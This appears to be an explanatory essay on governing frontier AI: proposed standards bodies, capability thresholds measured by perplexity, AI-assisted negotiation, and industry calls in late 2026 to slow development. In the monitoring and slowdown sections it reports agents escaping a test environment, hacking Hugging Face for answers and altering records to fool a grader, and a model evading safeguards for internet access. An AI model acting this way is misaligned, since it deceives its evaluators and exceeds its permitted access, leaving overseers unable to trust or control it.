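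Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled partly on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects the body to need industry money to attract good staff and pay for large tests. Industry funding would avoid the problem of public institutes' small budgets, but it would make the body depend on the companies it judged. Elon Musk would rather give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because he doubts that officials understand the technology well enough. Competitors have the skill to find faults but also a reason to exaggerate them.

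Voluntary rules can take effect years before a binding treaty does. In 1989, two UN agencies set up a voluntary system that let countries refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. Governments turned it into a treaty in 1998, which came into force in 2004. Without the voluntary system, importing countries would have waited 15 years for a common one.

Something similar may be starting in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do the same. He also thinks good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi likes this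 effect but objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

Governments could agree in advance that any model scoring above a certain level on a test needs particular safeguards. The requirement would then apply as soon as a model passed that level, without a new vote. Governments would have the political argument before anyone has a dangerous model to defend.

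OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would mainly require that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The company's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, used alongside other tests.

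Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the correct next words in a passage of *N* words, its perplexity is (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time.

Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text, but the text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI surpasses people, and perplexity is a strange measure of that because language models have predicted the next word better than people for years. Two models with the same perplexity may also differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with access to tools. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's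 *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That seems too pessimistic for a rule that needs only a rough warning, but a single score would be a poor basis for a ban.

Someone in government also has to understand the result. Britain's AI Security Institute employs people who can test frontier models, and other countries could copy it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that procurement and data privacy rules may keep officials from using advanced AI at important moments. They recommend fixing these rules early, along with the habit of choosing advisers for their loyalty. A government can make all of these reforms without other countries' agreement.

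### Using AI to govern AI

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes tools that could help institutions with several tasks. AI forecasters could warn of new dangers, and rivals that trusted the same forecaster might agree more about what was coming. AI systems could also help governments negotiate, and could inspect a site for treaty violations without revealing its secrets.

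AI negotiating tools might help governments find deals they would otherwise miss. Suppose one government would accept up to 40 inspections a year and the other needs at least 30. In public the first offers 20 and the second demands 50, so they conclude that no deal is possible. AI delegates that knew the true limits could settle on 35, report only that number and then delete the rest. But each government would still be tempted to lie to its own delegate in the hope of a better deal, and both would need to be sure that the delegates had deleted the information.

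Most of the evidence comes from easier problems than defending a country's security. In a study published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on several thousand people in Britain, who preferred its statements of their common ground to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

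Companies began using automated monitoring on a large scale well before any treaty body did. Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' outputs. They hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag suspicious requests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports early evidence from Anthropic that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem if a state wanted to cheat.

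An AI inspector might have to examine systems that try to deceive it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws when its agents broke out of their test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to look for answers to the test. The agents then altered the records of their work to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

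Governments would also depend on the companies they were trying to regulate, since those companies make the best models. A ministry that used an American model to assess a draft AI law would be relying on a company with a stake in that law. It could compare answers from several companies' models, but those models might share the same bias. China and the United States would each need a model that the other had not tampered with, and it is hard to prove that a model has not been tampered with.

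People would still have to make the decisions. Software can translate and summarise a draft treaty in minutes, but ministers need time to consult, argue and change their minds. If IMO cut its objection period from a year to a week, governments would accept rules that few of them had understood. Faster drafting also does not address why many talks are stuck. The pandemic negotiators, for example, know each other's positions well and still disagree about who gets the vaccines.

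Forethought acknowledges that a small group could also use coordination tools to take power and keep it. It adds that tools that let a government make commitments it can't reverse could be used for extortion, because a threat works better when nobody can call it off.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him within hours. Hassabis also supported him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the four biggest labs, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace in nine hours.

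Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or mount serious cyberattacks. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that he now considers the situation "totally different", because AI is helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents might do. He fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of them could take over large parts of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

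The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan from an Anthropic co-founder, who did not ask companies to stop training models. The first step is to put evaluators inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. The possible agreements range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

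Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to look after its own safety, and said that the threat of liability already gave companies a reason to do so. But liability gives little protection against a disaster that is too big for the company to pay for or that a competitor causes. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a position in between, welcoming deliberate pacing but not wanting a handful of companies to control it.

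The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile to the plan. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies have since taken some small steps. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems,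 according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 per cent of the cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait 50 to 75 per cent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

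The company's choice of the shorter wait is understandable, since it had just gone public and its competitors had not promised to wait too. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. At least some developers may therefore want reassurance about their competitors' standards more than they want to beat them, and embedded evaluators could provide that reassurance fairly cheaply.

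### How long before rivals catch up?

ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind the best public American models. The gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models, buy older training data cheaply or copy proven methods. So if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down somewhat too.

This gives a rough limit on what the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous capability seven months before Chinese companies. If the Americans slow down just enough that both reach it at the same time, they gain seven months for safety work, whether they pause completely or spread the delay over several years. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, they might gain as much as 13 or 14 months. Amodei's "year or two" is therefore at or beyond the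 limit unless China also slows down or the American lead grows.

Amodei wants to increase the lead over China through tighter chip controls and better protection against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises this part of the plan, citing a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version of the model, the leading country pauses while the other sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing may do more to bring about a joint slowdown than another export control would. But chip controls could still give the leading country more time if Beijing never becomes afraid.

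The article also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Evaluators inside the company could find out, but China and the United States would both have to let them in.

### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei accepts that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits. Both a halt and a slowdown would delay new medicines, but a slowdown might delay them by a year or two instead of decades.

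A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would create an AI cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply. Rules that applied only above a high capability threshold would spare most small companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to write a damning report. It would be safer for a government to pay evaluators, using public funds or a levy on all developers.

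Governments and charities can speed up protective technology, such as better information security or systems that detect new pathogens. Forethought points out that they can often do this without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require everyone's. Funders can pay for specialised data, performance tests and computing time. Gaining a few months could be enough if the defence then arrives before the threat. But the same tools can help attackers, and better general-purpose AI will often speed up both attack and defence.

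### Halving *r* or doubling *d*

The fastest ordinary IMO amendments take 18 months. If AI capability doubles every 131 days, it grows about 18-fold in that time.

| Change | Growth before the rule applies |
|---|---|
| None | 18-fold |
| Everyone stops for six weeks, once | 14-fold |
| Halve *r* to nine months | 4-fold |
| Double *d* to 262 days | 4-fold |
| Both | 2-fold |

A single short pause does little, because progress then resumes at the old speed. Halving *r* and doubling *d* have the same effect on this one rule, but doubling *d* is more useful overall because slower progress helps every treaty, law and safety test at once, while a faster procedure helps only the treaty that contains it. Slower progress also gives people time to notice the problem. It is much harder to achieve, though, because one major developer that refuses to slow down can keep *d* where it was.

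### What can wait for later AI?

One view is that people should work on making AI safe and leave other problems for later. If superintelligent AI is coming and does what people want, it might design better institutions than anyone can now, and if it doesn't do what people want, institutions may not matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view is right for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand will look like wasted effort if AI soon does it far better.

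Their test is whether a problem, or the best chance to solve it, will come before AI that can help. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and a later superintelligence would not help if that group controlled it. Other problems will come later, but people are setting the precedents now. For example, the rules governments write today for autonomous weapons may affect how large their drone armies become. Negotiating treaties, holding elections and training officials also take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.

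Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. Most governments would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. A country that has already won has no reason to make such a deal.

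The US government already thinks it is ahead, so it has less reason to want insurance against losing than a government facing even odds. The loser would also need some way to hold the winner to its promise. Both problems get worse as the lead grows, which is a reason to seek an agreement early.

Governments can also use the test to decide which parts of an AI treaty to settle first. They should agree early on who can inspect, who can block an amendment and how quickly changes take effect, because a country that takes the lead in AI will be less willing to share those powers. They can set the exact capability score or computing limit later, when they have better measurements, as long as the treaty includes a fast way to do so. However, it is hard to predict which abilities AI will acquire first. A government that defers a problem because it expects AI to help with it in time is relying on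 a forecast, and even specialists have recently misjudged the pace of AI by a wide margin.
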